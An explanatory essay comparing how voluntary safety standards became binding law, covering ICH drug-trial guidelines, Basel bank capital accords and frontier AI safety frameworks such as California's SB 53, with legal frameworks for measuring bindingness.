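# When voluntary safety commitments become binding rules: pharmaceutical guidelines, bank capital standards and frontier AI

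## Three sets of voluntary standards and who wrote them

Many of the safety rules that companies must obey today began as voluntary commitments, which are promises or standards that a company or authority adopts without a legal duty to do so. In 1988 bank supervisors from a dozen countries agreed on how much capital a bank should hold against its loans. In 1996 drug regulators and drug companies agreed on how to run trials of new medicines in people. Since 2023 the developers of the most capable AI models have published policies on how they test those models for severe dangers. All three sets of commitments have since passed into law, at least in part and in some countries.

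Some voluntary safety standards become law within a few years, while others take decades or never do. To explain why, we can draw on more than thirty years of history in medicines and banking, but only about three in AI. A comparison has to start with what the standards contain and who wrote them, because their authors differ more than the shared label "voluntary" suggests.

### The ICH and its guidelines

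The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes common technical guidelines for developing, approving and monitoring medicines. It began in April 1990 as a "Conference" and became a non-profit association under Swiss law in October 2015, when it changed its name to "Council". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Commission and Japan's health ministry founded it together with the drug industry's associations from the same three regions, according to *ICH*, a page by Germany's medicines regulator, BfArM. The European industry association, EFPIA, hosted the opening meeting in Brussels, according to its own *ICH* (2020).

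Companies had a commercial reason to take part. Before 1990 each country set its own requirements for drug development, and a firm that wanted to sell the same drug in Europe, Japan and the United States might have to repeat studies for each. In the ICH's thirtieth-anniversary history, Toshiyoshi Tominaga, a former vice-chair of its assembly from the Japanese side, describes how one set of data prepared to the guidelines can win approval from several authorities. Unlike some safety standards, the guidelines therefore also saved their users money.

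By mid-2021 the ICH had produced 67 guidelines, and it sorts them into four groups:

- Quality (24 guidelines) covers how companies make medicines and check their purity and shelf life. The newest is Q1, on testing how well a medicine keeps, which the ICH published in final form on 26 November 2026, according to RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* (2026).
- Safety (15) covers the tests that come before and alongside human trials, many of them in animals.
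- Efficacy (21) covers the design, conduct and reporting of trials in people. Guideline E6, on Good Clinical Practice (GCP), belongs here. It sets out the duties of the doctors who run a trial, the company that sponsors it, the monitors who check it and the boards that review its ethics.
- Multidisciplinary (7) covers whatever cuts across the rest, such as a common format for the application that a company sends to a regulator.

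An ICH guideline goes through five steps. First, a working group of experts from regulators and industry drafts and signs off a technical document. Second, all ICH members, including industry, must reach consensus on the document, and then the regulators alone adopt it as a draft guideline. Third, the regulators put the draft out for public comment in their own regions, and the working group revises it. Fourth, the regulators adopt the final text, without a vote from industry. Fifth, the guideline is implemented country by country.

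Many of the guidelines predate the rule that regulators have the last word. The ICH's steering committee agreed to that rule only in 2012, sixteen years after the first version of E6. Industry also keeps a formal role in running the organisation. The European, American and Japanese industry associations sit on the management committee beside the regulators, according to EUPATI's training page for patients, *International Council on Harmonisation (ICH)*.

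The ICH has no power over drug companies. Its regulatory members adopt the guidelines and "are expected to implement them", according to the European Medicines Agency's *International Council on Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Registration of Pharmaceuticals*. The entry rules give this expectation some force, since an authority that wants to join as a regulatory member must first show that it has implemented guidelines. Membership has still grown from six founders to 25 members, with 43 observers, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements* (2026).

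### The Basel Committee

Banking has an older forum, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which commercial banks have no seat. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a group of large industrial economies, set it up at the end of 1974, after the failure of the West German bank Herstatt and other disturbances in the currency and banking markets. It now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions, all of them central banks or bank supervisors. Germany, for example, sends a member of the Bundesbank's executive board and the head of banking supervision at BaFin, the financial regulator, according to the Bundesbank's *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision*.

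The Basel Committee's best-known standards concern bank capital. They are not binding by themselves. Under the Committee's *Charter*, its decisions "do not have legal force". *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Post-crisis International Governance* (Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz, 2023) explains that the charter is not a treaty, and that the Committee is neither an international organisation nor a legal person. Agreements among its members are therefore not a source of law. Lawyers use the term "soft law" for written standards that authorities or firms agree on to guide conduct, but that no court will enforce.

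The Basel Committee relies on its members' promises. It decides by consensus, so no member has to adopt a standard over its own objection. Members' representatives should be senior enough to commit their institutions, and each member promises to apply the standards at home by a date the Committee sets. A member that breaks this promise faces no legal penalty, which Delimatsis and colleagues count among the reasons some countries have applied the standards poorly. The standards don't bind a bank until its own authorities write them into national rules, a step called transposition.

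### What a capital requirement does

A bank funds most of its loans with money it owes to others, chiefly its depositors. The rest, called capital, comes from shareholders and a few other sources that can also absorb losses. When borrowers default, the losses reduce capital first, and depositors are in danger only once it is gone. A capital requirement sets the minimum capital a bank must have, as a share of its assets.

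Counting every asset at face value would treat a government bond like a loan to a struggling shipyard, so the supervisors weighted assets by risk. In the Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), the accord that people now call Basel I, they chose five weights (0, 10, 20, 50 and 100%) and a minimum ratio of 8%. The sum is short:

minimum capital = 8% × risk weight × amount lent

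Suppose a bank lends $100 million to a private company. The risk weight is 100%, so the bank needs capital equal to 8% of the full amount, or $8 million, and it can raise the other $92 million from depositors and lenders. If it puts the same $100 million into home mortgages, the risk weight is 50%, so only $50 million counts and the bank needs $4 million of capital. The Committee's reason for the lower weight was that such loans "have a very low record of loss in most countries".

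| $100 million lent to | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount | Minimum capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private company | 100% | $100 million | $8 million |
| Home buyers, fully secured by mortgages | 50% | $50 million | $4 million |
| A bank in an OECD country | 20% | $20 million | $1.6 million |
| The government of an OECD country | 0% | $0 | $0 |

The OECD is a group of mostly rich countries. National supervisors could give government debt a low weight instead of zero. At least half of the minimum had to be core capital, meaning shareholders' equity and published reserves. The rest could include weaker forms of capital, such as general provisions for future losses or long-term debt that ranks behind the bank's other debts.

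Small changes in these numbers shift a lot of money. A bank can use the same $8 million of capital to support $100 million of company loans or $200 million of mortgages. The weights affect a bank's choice of business as well as its safety, so any bank had good reason to care who set them.

Bank supervisors set the Basel capital standards. The Basel Committee published proposals in December 1987 and took comments before settling the text in July 1988. It had asked whether to treat all foreign borrowers as riskier than domestic ones or to draw up a list of countries in good standing. Banks and their associations overwhelmingly preferred the list, and the Committee adopted it. The European Community's own rules were another reason to do so. Banks had much less influence on the definition of capital. The Committee said at the time that it had rejected a range of comments because they would have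 weakened the emphasis on high-quality capital. It also turned down a request from one of its member countries to apply the 50% weight to a wider class of mortgage loans, though a footnote records that the country felt strongly about it.

### Frontier safety frameworks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests such models for severe risks and what it will do when one crosses a stated threshold. Anthropic published the first well-known one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within about eight months.

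In a typical framework, the company names a few dangers it considers grave, such as a model helping someone with little training to make a biological weapon. For each danger, it describes a level of ability that would call for stronger protections, and it tests new models against that level. If a model reaches it, the company promises to put those protections in place before going further. Examples include tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and filters that block dangerous requests.

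California has since made much of this a legal requirement. Under SB 53, a state law of September 2025, a large developer's framework must explain how the company identifies, assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also cover independent assessments, internal governance, the protection of unreleased weights and the response to incidents, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*. Brookings judges that much of the law codifies what the major companies already claimed to be doing. The law's requirements are therefore a fair guide to the voluntary documents as well, though the companies' actual practices may differ from what they claim.

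Besides the frameworks, AI companies have made two sets of pledges. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their models internally and externally before release, protect unreleased weights and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds in those frameworks.

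### Who has to agree to the text

Governments brought the companies together for both pledges and announced the result. By contrast, each company writes its own framework, sets its own thresholds and, where no law prevents it, can change them without anyone's consent. The frameworks have no equivalent of the vote that drug regulators take on a finished ICH guideline, or of the Basel Committee's refusal to loosen the definition of capital when banks asked for it.

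Who writes a standard determines who is already committed to it when it appears, though others can influence the text. Delimatsis and colleagues argue that large banks and their associations had a disproportionate say over the Basel standards without ever holding a seat. The supervisors who agreed the 1988 accord worked for agencies that oversaw banks, and they expected that some countries could introduce the new rules fairly quickly without legislation. The regulators in the ICH work for agencies that decide whether a medicine may be sold. No such official is already committed to an AI company's framework, so a government that wants to enforce one must first find or create an authority to do so, then decide whether to write the content itself or let the company write it. California requires large developers to have a framework, publish it and review it every year, but lets them write it.

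## What makes a commitment binding

A useful comparison of California's law with a capital requirement or a drug guideline covers what a company must do under each and what a public authority can do if the company refuses.

### A definition of hardening

A voluntary commitment hardens when its content becomes a duty that a public authority can enforce. The original document may stay voluntary. The 1988 Basel accord never acquired legal force, but its 8% capital ratio did once national authorities wrote it into their own rules. An industry association that expels members for breaking its code has not hardened the code, because the association is not a public authority. A commitment has hardened even if the authority never uses its power to enforce the duty.

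Some lawyers use "hardening" more loosely. In *A Framework for Understanding "Soft Law"*, Gruchalla-Wesierski wrote that the mere presence of soft law promotes a "hardening" of international relations. Under the narrower definition, a standard can shape conduct for decades without hardening.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, describe how law-like an arrangement is along three dimensions:

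- Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds the people or states it addresses.
- Precision is how clearly the rule specifies what they must do.
- Delegation is how much authority a third party, such as a court or an agency, has to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes about it.

They wrote about agreements between states, but their model of full legalization is a domestic statute, such as one that caps emissions of a pollutant. Each dimension is a matter of degree, and each can vary without the others. Their own examples show how far apart the three can be:

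| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act (US competition law) | High | Low | High |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1985 | High | Low | Low |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1987 | High | High | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act on European security, 1975 | Low | High | Low |

The Sherman Act bans conspiracies "in restraint of trade" and leaves the courts to decide what those are. The 1985 ozone convention was a binding treaty, but most of its commitments were general or only encouraged action. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol added detailed rules, which made the ozone agreements more precise while obligation stayed high and delegation low.

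A precise rule isn't always a strict one. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally go at 50 miles per hour. A sign that reads "drive slowly" may slow them down more than a speed limit of 55.

The 1988 Basel accord belongs with the Helsinki Final Act in this scheme. Its numbers were exact, but it was not binding and no court could rule on it. When a country wrote the accord into its own law, obligation rose and a bank supervisor gained authority to apply the rules, though the calculations could stay the same. Hardening always involves a rise in obligation and a public body with power to act, but precision can rise or fall. For instance, a legislature could replace a long technical guideline with a one-line duty to follow good practice.

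The international lawyer Goldmann questions whether bindingness is the right place to draw a line, because some binding treaties are too vague to guide anyone's conduct, while much soft law looks like a refined legal regime. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, sensibly answer that an instrument either binds or does not for a judge, but the people negotiating it have a range of choices about wording and enforcement. The definition of hardening is based on the judge's view, because a company that wants to depart from a standard needs to know what an authority can do about it. The three dimensions cover the negotiators' choices.

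### A ladder of bindingness

Between a policy that a company can delete tomorrow and a statute with fines, there are several intermediate forms.

| Form | What the company owes | What an authority can do | Has the content hardened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private policy | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| Public pledge | Not to mislead people about what it does | Sue for deception, in some cases | No |
| Official guidance that allows another method | To meet the underlying law, by any adequate method | Reject a method that falls short of the law | Usually not |
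| Standard that a statute requires people to take into account | To consider the standard and have reasons for departing from it | Act against a company that ignored it | In part |
| Condition of a licence or market approval | To meet the standard if it wants to trade | Refuse or withdraw permission | Yes |
| Statutory duty with penalties | To meet the standard | Fine or prosecute | Yes |

A public pledge carries some legal risk in the United States, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business conduct. A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, which covers a draft policy statement of July 2026. AI companies made pledges to the White House in July 2023. Four days later, a law firm's note,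 *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), argued that the FTC could enforce them. The FTC has also warned companies that sell access to AI models that they must keep their promises to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", as quoted in MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*.

The FTC's cases suggest that this protection is narrow. The agency pursued the health companies GoodRx and BetterHelp for alledgedly disclosing customers' data for advertising after promising to keep it confidential. Sayyed (2026), in a comment on the draft statement, lists recent cases over claims about how well AI products work, including ones against DoNotPay and Evolv Technologies. Customers care about their own data and whether a product works. A promise to test a model for help with biological weapons mostly protects people who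 never bought anything from the company, so the FTC might struggle to show that breaking it misled consumers about something material to them. The duty is also only to be truthful, so a company that openly announces the end of its promised testing does not deceive customers who sign up afterwards.

In official guidance, a regulator describes a method it will accept and leaves companies free to justify another. A statute can go further and require people to take a standard into account, as European law does with the ICH's guideline on Good Clinical Practice. A company may still depart from the standard, but it must consider it first.

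An authority that wants to fine a company has to discover and prove a breach, while one that grants market approval can wait for the company to bring it evidence, because the company can't sell anything until it does. Losing the right to sell a successful medicine can also hurt a company far more than a modest fine, so the ladder is only a rough order. Abbott and colleagues likewise offer their own ranking of agreements as an indication and not a strict order.

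### Publishing a policy, following it and meeting someone else's standard

People often say that a law "requires safety frameworks" without saying which duty it imposes. A developer might, for example, publish a policy of testing every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and of delaying release if the model scores above a threshold the developer has chosen.

If the law only requires a developer to publish a safety policy, the developer can skip a test the policy promises and still comply. If the law also requires the developer to follow its policy, skipping the test is a violation, but the developer can change the policy first, by raising the threshold or testing only some models. If the developer must meet a standard set by someone else, such as a regulator's own threshold, rewriting the policy doesn't change what the developer has to do.

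Capital requirements are of this last kind. California's SB 53 combines the first two. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In its analysis of an earlier draft, the California Assembly (2025) noted that the bill did not "prescribe any particular standards" for developers' plans.

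A law that requires companies to follow their own policies can discourage specific promises, because the more specific a promise is, the more ways there are to break it. A developer that commits to named tests and numerical thresholds takes a bigger legal risk than a rival that promises "appropriate" evaluations. Policies may therefore become more binding but less precise, unless an authority also sets a minimum for what they must contain.

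### Hard cases

A drug regulator may publish a guideline and tell companies they can use other methods, yet every applicant may follow it because a rejected application could set a company back by years. The guideline has become binding if the regulator can refuse approval because a company departed from it, even if it is labelled optional on its first page. If the regulator must instead approve a company that proves its medicine safe in another way, the company's duty is to prove safety, and the guideline is just a convenient way to do so.

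The distinction between binding and non-binding rules matters to a company with a better method than the one in a guideline, because the company can use that method only if the guideline is optional in practice. Some scholars would object that companies behave the same way whether or not a guideline is binding, which is a fair description of most applicants most of the time. Shaffer and Pollack describe a "constructivist" school that studies how norms shape conduct and regards a sharp line between binding and non-binding rules as an illusion.

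Governments can face similar pressure. Since 2012 the Basel Committee has had its members assess one another's national rules, grade them from "compliant" to "non-compliant", and publish the results. Delimatsis and colleagues explain that a poor grade can damage a country's credibility, unsettle investors in its banks and lead foreign supervisors to place extra requirements on those banks. This pressure makes the standards harder to ignore but creates no legal duty. Under the definition, their content becomes binding only when a country puts it into national law.

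Weak enforcement does not undo the hardening of a standard that has been copied into law. For example, Lyngen (2012), in *Basel III*, reports that Japan under-enforced the first Basel accord's requirements after an economic downturn made them prohibitively expensive for Japanese banks. However, a statute that gives no authority the power to enforce it fails the test for hardening. Abbott and colleagues also leave compliance out of their definition, so that it remains possible to ask whether making a rule more law-like leads people to obey it. Shaffer and Pollack, following the legal scholar Kal Raustiala, distinguish compliance from effectiveness. A bank that already had 10% capital complies with an 8% minimum from the first day, even though the rule has not changed its conduct.

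Some codes are optional but give their signatories an easier way to show that they comply with a law. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is an example. The duties in the EU's AI Act bind companies whether or not they sign the code, and a signatory that departs from it has to show compliance by other means. The code itself is therefore closer to official guidance than to a binding rule.

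SB 53 has a stronger version of this arrangement for reports of safety incidents. California may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to its own reporting rules. A developer can then declare that it will comply with state law by meeting the federal standard, and it violates state law if it falls short. A company could therefore make nonbinding federal guidance binding on itself, and later undo this by revoking its declaration.

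### Whether a standard should harden

Hardening is not always an improvement. Shaffer and Pollack set out the case for soft law, drawing largely on Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who helped devise the three dimensions. Soft law is quicker and easier to negotiate, and its makers can revise it as they learn. States may also cooperate more ambitiously when they don't have to worry about enforcement. Abbott and Snidal accept that soft law is sometimes a "way station" to hard law, but think it "often" preferable in its own right. Voluntary cooperation between bank supervisors in Europe was a way station. Alford's *The Operation of Supervisory Colleges in EU Banking Supervision* traces how it went from voluntary practice to EU regulations and directives over fifty years.

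Expertise is another advantage. Delimatsis and colleagues note that specialised agencies rely on soft law in finance because the subject is technical and markets change quickly. A similar argument applies to frontier AI. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are still new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. One of its examples of a specific rule is a requirement to train models with human feedback, a common method that uses people's ratings to steer a model's behaviour. If a legislature had written such a rule, developers would have had to keep using that method even after finding a better one. Detailed rules can also encourage companies to comply on paper without making anything safer.

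These are good objections to detailed rules, but weaker objections to law itself. Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments first make broad safety principles mandatory, have regulators and outside parties closely monitor how developers apply them, and urgently build up regulators' capacity. The rules should probably become more specific over time. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, this starting point resembles the Sherman Act, with high obligation, low precision and a capable body to fill in the detail.

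However, broad principles leave companies less certain of what is expected and are more expensive to enforce. They also work only if regulators who know too little to write detailed rules can still judge a company's practices. If regulators can't, the company will largely decide for itself what a broad duty means. Abbott and colleagues observe this in international relations, where courts and agencies are often weak and the parties bound by a vague rule usually interpret it themselves.

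The main argument for law is that voluntary restraint rewards free riders, who benefit from other people's caution without being cautious themselves. If two AI developers could each spend an extra month testing a new model and only one did, it would lose customers to the other. Both might accept the delay if each knew the other faced it too. Schuett and colleagues expect market incentives to push developers to spend too little on safety, partly because much of the harm from an accident would fall on outsiders. The damage could even exceed what the developer can pay.

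In *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, Scott and Stephan question relying on sanctions, because studies of private contracts provide some evidence that the threat of punishment can crowd out people's willingness to keep their word. But this willingness is less useful between competitors who each stand to gain by breaking a promise first.

A more serious limitation of national law is that it only stops free riding within one country. Lyngen describes how higher capital requirements in the United States alone would have limited lending by American banks and left foreign banks free to lend more. Governments then face the competitive problem that companies faced before, and only some form of international agreement can deal with it.

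A commitment is also harder to withdraw from once it is law. A company under pressure from investors or rivals can drop a private policy in an afternoon, whereas a legislature usually needs months to repeal a statute. Delimatsis and colleagues note that domestic interests can override a Basel standard more easily because it has no legal force.

Still, weak enforcement gave Japan's banks relief without a repeal. Lawmakers can also write exits into a binding text. Abbott and colleagues note that most arms control agreements let a country withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. And negotiators bargain longer and harder over words that will bind them, so a statute may demand less than the pledge it replaces.

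## How the ICH guidelines entered national law

The ICH approved E6, its guideline on Good Clinical Practice, in May 1996. Japan made its content binding regulation within a year, while the European Union took until 2004. The United States has never written the guideline itself into its rules, although it now rejects evidence from foreign trials that do not meet a very similar standard. Drug companies had reason to follow E6 before any of these laws took effect, because the regulators who had adopted it also decided which medicines could be sold.

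### Who can block a guideline

Any ICH member or observer can propose a topic. The management committee reviews the proposals once a year, and the assembly of all members then decides. After that, a guideline needs a different set of agreements at each stage.

| Stage | Who has to agree | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of topic | All members or, failing that, a majority of regulators | Regulators |
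| Step 1: drafting | The whole working group, industry included | Any party can delay it, but regulators can settle the matter |
| Step 2: draft guideline | All members on the technical text, then regulators alone | Industry can delay it, regulators can block it |
| Step 3: public comment | Regulators' experts, who sign the revised text | Regulators |
| Step 4: adoption | Regulators, by consensus or by vote | Regulators |
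| Step 5: implementation | Each regulator, and its legislature if the law has to change | National authorities |

Industry's experts still discuss the public comments at Step 3, according to EUPATI, but they don't sign the result. If the members can't reach consensus, the regulators "will have the final say", according to Lenita Lindström, the European Commission official who chairs the ICH assembly (*ICH guideline development and legal standing of ICH E6 in the EU*, 2025). She also says the final wording is often a compromise, so a company that can't veto a guideline may still get part of what it wants.

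ICH members rarely vote. According to the ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication*, they had approved every topic by consensus as of 2021. During the twice-yearly meetings, members gather in the evenings to find out which working groups are stuck, and their representatives then approach their counterparts to resolve the disagreement.

Industry had a stronger position when the ICH wrote E6. *Global harmonization through public-private partnership* (Dagron, 2012) describes the industry associations as parties "on equal footing" with the regulators, and the drug industry's international federation ran the secretariat. The 2015 reform built the regulators' right to make the final decision into a new legal structure. According to *ICH Reform* (Lindström-Gommers, 2016), a presentation by the same official, the ICH also wanted to publish more about its work, admit more countries and more branches of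 the industry, and depend less on industry money by charging all members a fee.

The ICH's regulatory members promise to implement its guidelines. The ICH can't force them to do so at Step 5, but it distinguishes three degrees of implementation. In the first, a regulator declares that it has implemented a guideline, usually by publishing it. In the second, it has implemented the guideline without changes, or only with changes that it can justify and that add no burden. In the third, it applies the guideline consistently in practice. A country can therefore fall short by adding a requirement as well as by leaving one out, whereas a Basel capital ratio is a minimum that any country may exceed.

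To check on its members, the ICH hired an outside research centre to survey regulators and about 30 drug companies. The two groups generally agreed on which guidelines were in use. The survey did not include trial participants, whom E6 is meant to protect.

### E6 in Japan and the European Union

Japan's health ministry issued Good Clinical Practice as a ministerial ordinance in March 1997. A ministerial ordinance is a binding regulation that a ministry makes under a statute, in this case the Pharmaceutical Affairs Law. A sponsor in Japan therefore has to comply with the ordinance even where it differs from the ICH guideline.

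The scientific committee of the European Union's medicines agency first adopted E6 as a guideline, which took effect in January 1997. That October, the European Commission's proposal for a law on clinical trials appeared in the EU's official journal. Parliament gave its opinion in November 1998, the member states' governments settled their position in July 2000, and the law passed in April 2001 as the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/20/EC* (2001). A directive tells governments what their own laws must achieve, so each country then had to write its requirements into national law and apply the new rules by May 2004.

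The directive required everyone who ran a trial of a medicine to design, conduct and report it "in accordance with the principles of good clinical practice". It exempted only studies that merely observe patients during ordinary treatment. Member states had to appoint inspectors, who could visit trial sites, laboratories and sponsors' premises. The directive also set conditions for trials in children and in adults who can't consent.

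E6 barely figured in this directive, which mentioned the ICH once, in its preamble, as a suitable forum for harmonising technical requirements. The directive left the Commission to spell out the principles of Good Clinical Practice, which took another four years. The European Commission's *Commission Directive 2005/28/EC* (2005) refers in its preamble to the ICH's consensus on Good Clinical Practice and adds that it "should be taken into account". A preamble explains a law's purpose but imposes no duty of its own. The binding articles contain a handful of short principles, such as that the rights and safety of participants come before the interests of science and society. They also require the investigator and sponsor to "consider all relevant guidance". A sponsor could therefore depart from a detail of E6 for good reasons and still comply.

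*Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (European Parliament and Council, 2014), which replaced the 2001 directive, was the first EU law to refer to the ICH guideline in a binding article. As a regulation, it needs no transposition into national law, and it has applied in every member state since January 2022. Article 47 requires sponsors and investigators to run a trial "in accordance with" the principles of good clinical practice and to "take appropriate account of" the ICH guidelines. European law therefore still binds sponsors more tightly to the principles than to the much longer ICH text.

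### The American rule on foreign trials

The FDA adopted E6 as guidance on 9 May 1997, and it has remained guidance since. FDA guidance documents carry a notice that they do not "bind FDA or the public" and that a company may use another approach if it satisfies the statutes and regulations. This made little difference to many trials, because those run under an investigational new drug application already had to follow the FDA's own regulations on consent, ethical review and record-keeping. A company must file such an application before it tests an unapproved drug on people in the United States.

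A company could run a trial abroad without filing anything with the FDA beforehand and later submit the results to support an American application. Until 2008, such a trial had to follow either local law or the 1989 version of the Declaration of Helsinki (the World Medical Association's statement of ethical principles for research on people), whichever protected participants better. The FDA's *Human Subject Protection; Foreign Clinical Studies* (2008) replaced this test. Since 27 October 2008, the agency has accepted such a trial as support for an application only if the researchers conducted it "in accordance with" Good Clinical Practice and inspectors can check the data on site.

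The FDA wrote its own definition of Good Clinical Practice into the rule and did not cite E6, although it considered the two consistent. It had just removed the Declaration of Helsinki from its regulations and had little reason to add another outside document. The World Medical Association could revise the Declaration without the FDA's consent, and a new version might conflict with American law. The US government already had reservations about the 2000 version, including about the use of placebos.

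Health advocates argued that the change weakened ethical protections, as Relias Media's *FDA amended rule on non-IND foreign trials criticized* reports, and several commenters on the draft called the Declaration the international standard for ethical research. The FDA replied that Good Clinical Practice also protects participants' rights and safety, and gives more detail on how to monitor a trial and keep its data reliable. Both sides had a point, since detailed rules for running a trial can still leave open an ethical question that the Declaration answers.

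The American rule sets a condition for using foreign trial results as evidence. A company that runs a substandard trial in another country without involving the FDA does not break this rule, but it can't use the results to win approval. The FDA will still examine the results in case they reveal a danger. It can waive any of the requirements if a company asks.

### E6(R3) and the British law of 2026

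The ICH adopted the third version of the guideline, E6(R3), on 6 January 2025. This version separates a short set of principles from annexes that explain how to meet them, and allows sponsors to scale their procedures to the risks of each trial. For instance, a small trial of a familiar drug may need less monitoring than the first human test of a new one. E6(R3) took effect in the EU in July 2025, and the FDA published it as guidance that September.

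The United Kingdom went further. Its medicines regulator, the MHRA, became a full member of the ICH in May 2022, after the country left the EU. Since 28 April 2026, British regulations have required anyone conducting a trial to follow the conditions and principles of Good Clinical Practice, including those in the ICH guideline "as amended from time to time", according to the MHRA's *Clinical trials for medicines*.

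Those last words mean that the duty in British law will change whenever the ICH revises its principles, without a new vote in Parliament. The government laid the regulations before Parliament on 12 December 2024, more than three weeks before the ICH adopted even the version they now enforce.

The FDA had refused in 2008 to let revisions by an outside body, the World Medical Association, cause this kind of trouble. The British government had less to fear from the ICH, because the MHRA takes part in the ICH's decisions, though it can't dictate them. If the other regulators agreed on a principle that Britain disliked, the government would have to amend its own regulations to avoid following it.

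Only the principles bind in this way. Sponsors and investigators must "have regard to" the annexes, as they must to all relevant guidance. A university that runs a trial but doesn't plan to seek approval for a drug can set aside parts of the annexes if it records a sound reason. If a company intends to use a trial in an application for approval, the MHRA expects it to comply with the annexes as well. The legal wording is the same in both cases, but the company needs the regulator to approve its drug.

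### Why Europe adopted the filing format faster

The Common Technical Document, guideline M4, prescribes how a company should arrange its application to sell a new medicine. The ICH agreed it in 2000. It has five modules:

1. Forms and information specific to each region
2. Summaries of the evidence
3. Data on quality and manufacturing
4. Reports of laboratory and animal studies
5. Reports of trials in people

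The EU and Japan made the format compulsory in July 2003, less than three years after the ICH agreed it. Dagron explains that the European requirement is in an annex to the general directive on medicines and covers every type of application. E6 did not reach a directive for five years, and national laws did not have to apply it for another three.

A standard layout was easier to accept because it covers matters such as where a company puts the results of an animal study, rather than when a child may take part in a trial. Companies also stood to gain from preparing most of an application once and sending it to three regulators. The layout is also easy to enforce, since an official can quickly see that a module is missing, while checking how a hospital treated its trial participants requires a visit from a trained inspector.

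The legal route for the format was also shorter, because the Commission could insert it by amending a technical annex with the help of a committee of national officials. The law on trials had to go through the Parliament and the Council, and it placed new duties on hospitals, universities and ethics committees as well as drug companies.

The experience of the other two founders suggests that the legal route mattered more than the subject. Japan took longer to adopt the format than to adopt E6, which its ministry could issue as an ordinance. The FDA strongly recommended the format from 2003, but made the electronic version compulsory for new drug applications only in May 2017, after Congress had given it a specific power to require electronic filing. The same uncontroversial document therefore took under three years to become compulsory where the authorities had a convenient power to require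 it, and more than sixteen where they did not. The comparison is a little unfair to the FDA, because companies that had already prepared an application in the common format for Europe and Japan had good reason to use it in the United States too.

### How a guideline can bind before a law names it

Companies have needed approval to sell a new medicine since 1962 in the United States and 1965 in the European Community. Legislators introduced or tightened these requirements after drug disasters, above all thalidomide, which harmed patients in almost every developed country. An applicant must show that its product works, is safe in normal use and is of good quality. Regulators had held the legal power to refuse approval for about three decades when the ICH finished E6.

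The approval laws leave much undefined about what counts as enough evidence. Suppose a company has developed a pill for mild high blood pressure, which patients will take for years. ICH guideline E1 recommends testing such a drug on 300 to 600 patients for six months. If the company has tested only 150, it can argue that this was enough. But the officials reviewing the application work for an agency that helped write the guideline. They will want to know why the company departed from it, and if they are not convinced, the company may have to run another trial.

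The number is open to dispute because some side effects appear only after more than six months of treatment. Dagron regards the recommendation as a political choice to rely more on monitoring after a drug goes on sale. But a company that follows E1 does not have to defend that choice, because the regulators made it when they adopted the guideline.

The European Medicines Agency describes its scientific guidelines as soft law with a "quasi-binding character" when they specify how to meet a legal obligation. A German court has treated the ICH guidelines as evidence of the state of the art in drug development. Dagron says an applicant may depart from a guideline if it gives reasons, so her conclusion that applicants in practice "have no other choice" but to follow the guidelines is slightly too strong. A company that follows a guideline can expect the regulator to accept its method, while one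 that doesn't must first prove that its own method is as good.

The Common Technical Document reinforces this effect because its modules have a place for each kind of study the other guidelines describe. An applicant that skips a study has to leave a visible gap or explain the omission.

Through approval, a regulator can enforce standards only on the evidence it receives. Lindström notes that every trial in an EU marketing application must meet Good Clinical Practice, wherever it took place. But a hospital that compares how well two old, cheap drugs work may never apply for approval. For such trials, E6 remained optional in Europe until the 2001 directive took effect. The directive also gave inspectors a reason to visit trials in progress, when they could still protect participants, whereas a regulator that learns of a badly run trial from an application can only reject the results.

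### How the guidelines reached other countries

The rules on evidence also spread E6 abroad. A clinic in a country with no link to the ICH has to follow Good Clinical Practice if a sponsor wants to use its patients' data in Europe or the United States, even if the clinic's own government has not adopted any ICH guideline.

Canada and Switzerland had observed the ICH's work from the beginning without a vote, and their regulators chose to adopt most of the guidelines. The Swiss regulator, Swissmedic, treats a guideline as the current state of science and technology once the ICH has approved it, and applies it as soon as it appears on the ICH's website, according to Swissmedic's *ICH Assembly in Kobe, Japan, 2 to 7 June 2018* (2018).

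Other countries became involved in stages. In 1999 the ICH set up a group to cooperate with regional bodies from Asia, the Americas, southern Africa and the Gulf. In 2007 it invited eight individual regulators, including those of Brazil, China and India. The invitation depended on whether they used or planned to use the guidelines, and on whether their countries supplied ingredients, medicines or trial data to the ICH's founding regions. Regulators from outside the ICH could not send experts to its working groups until 2011, so they had no formal part in drafting for its first 21 years.

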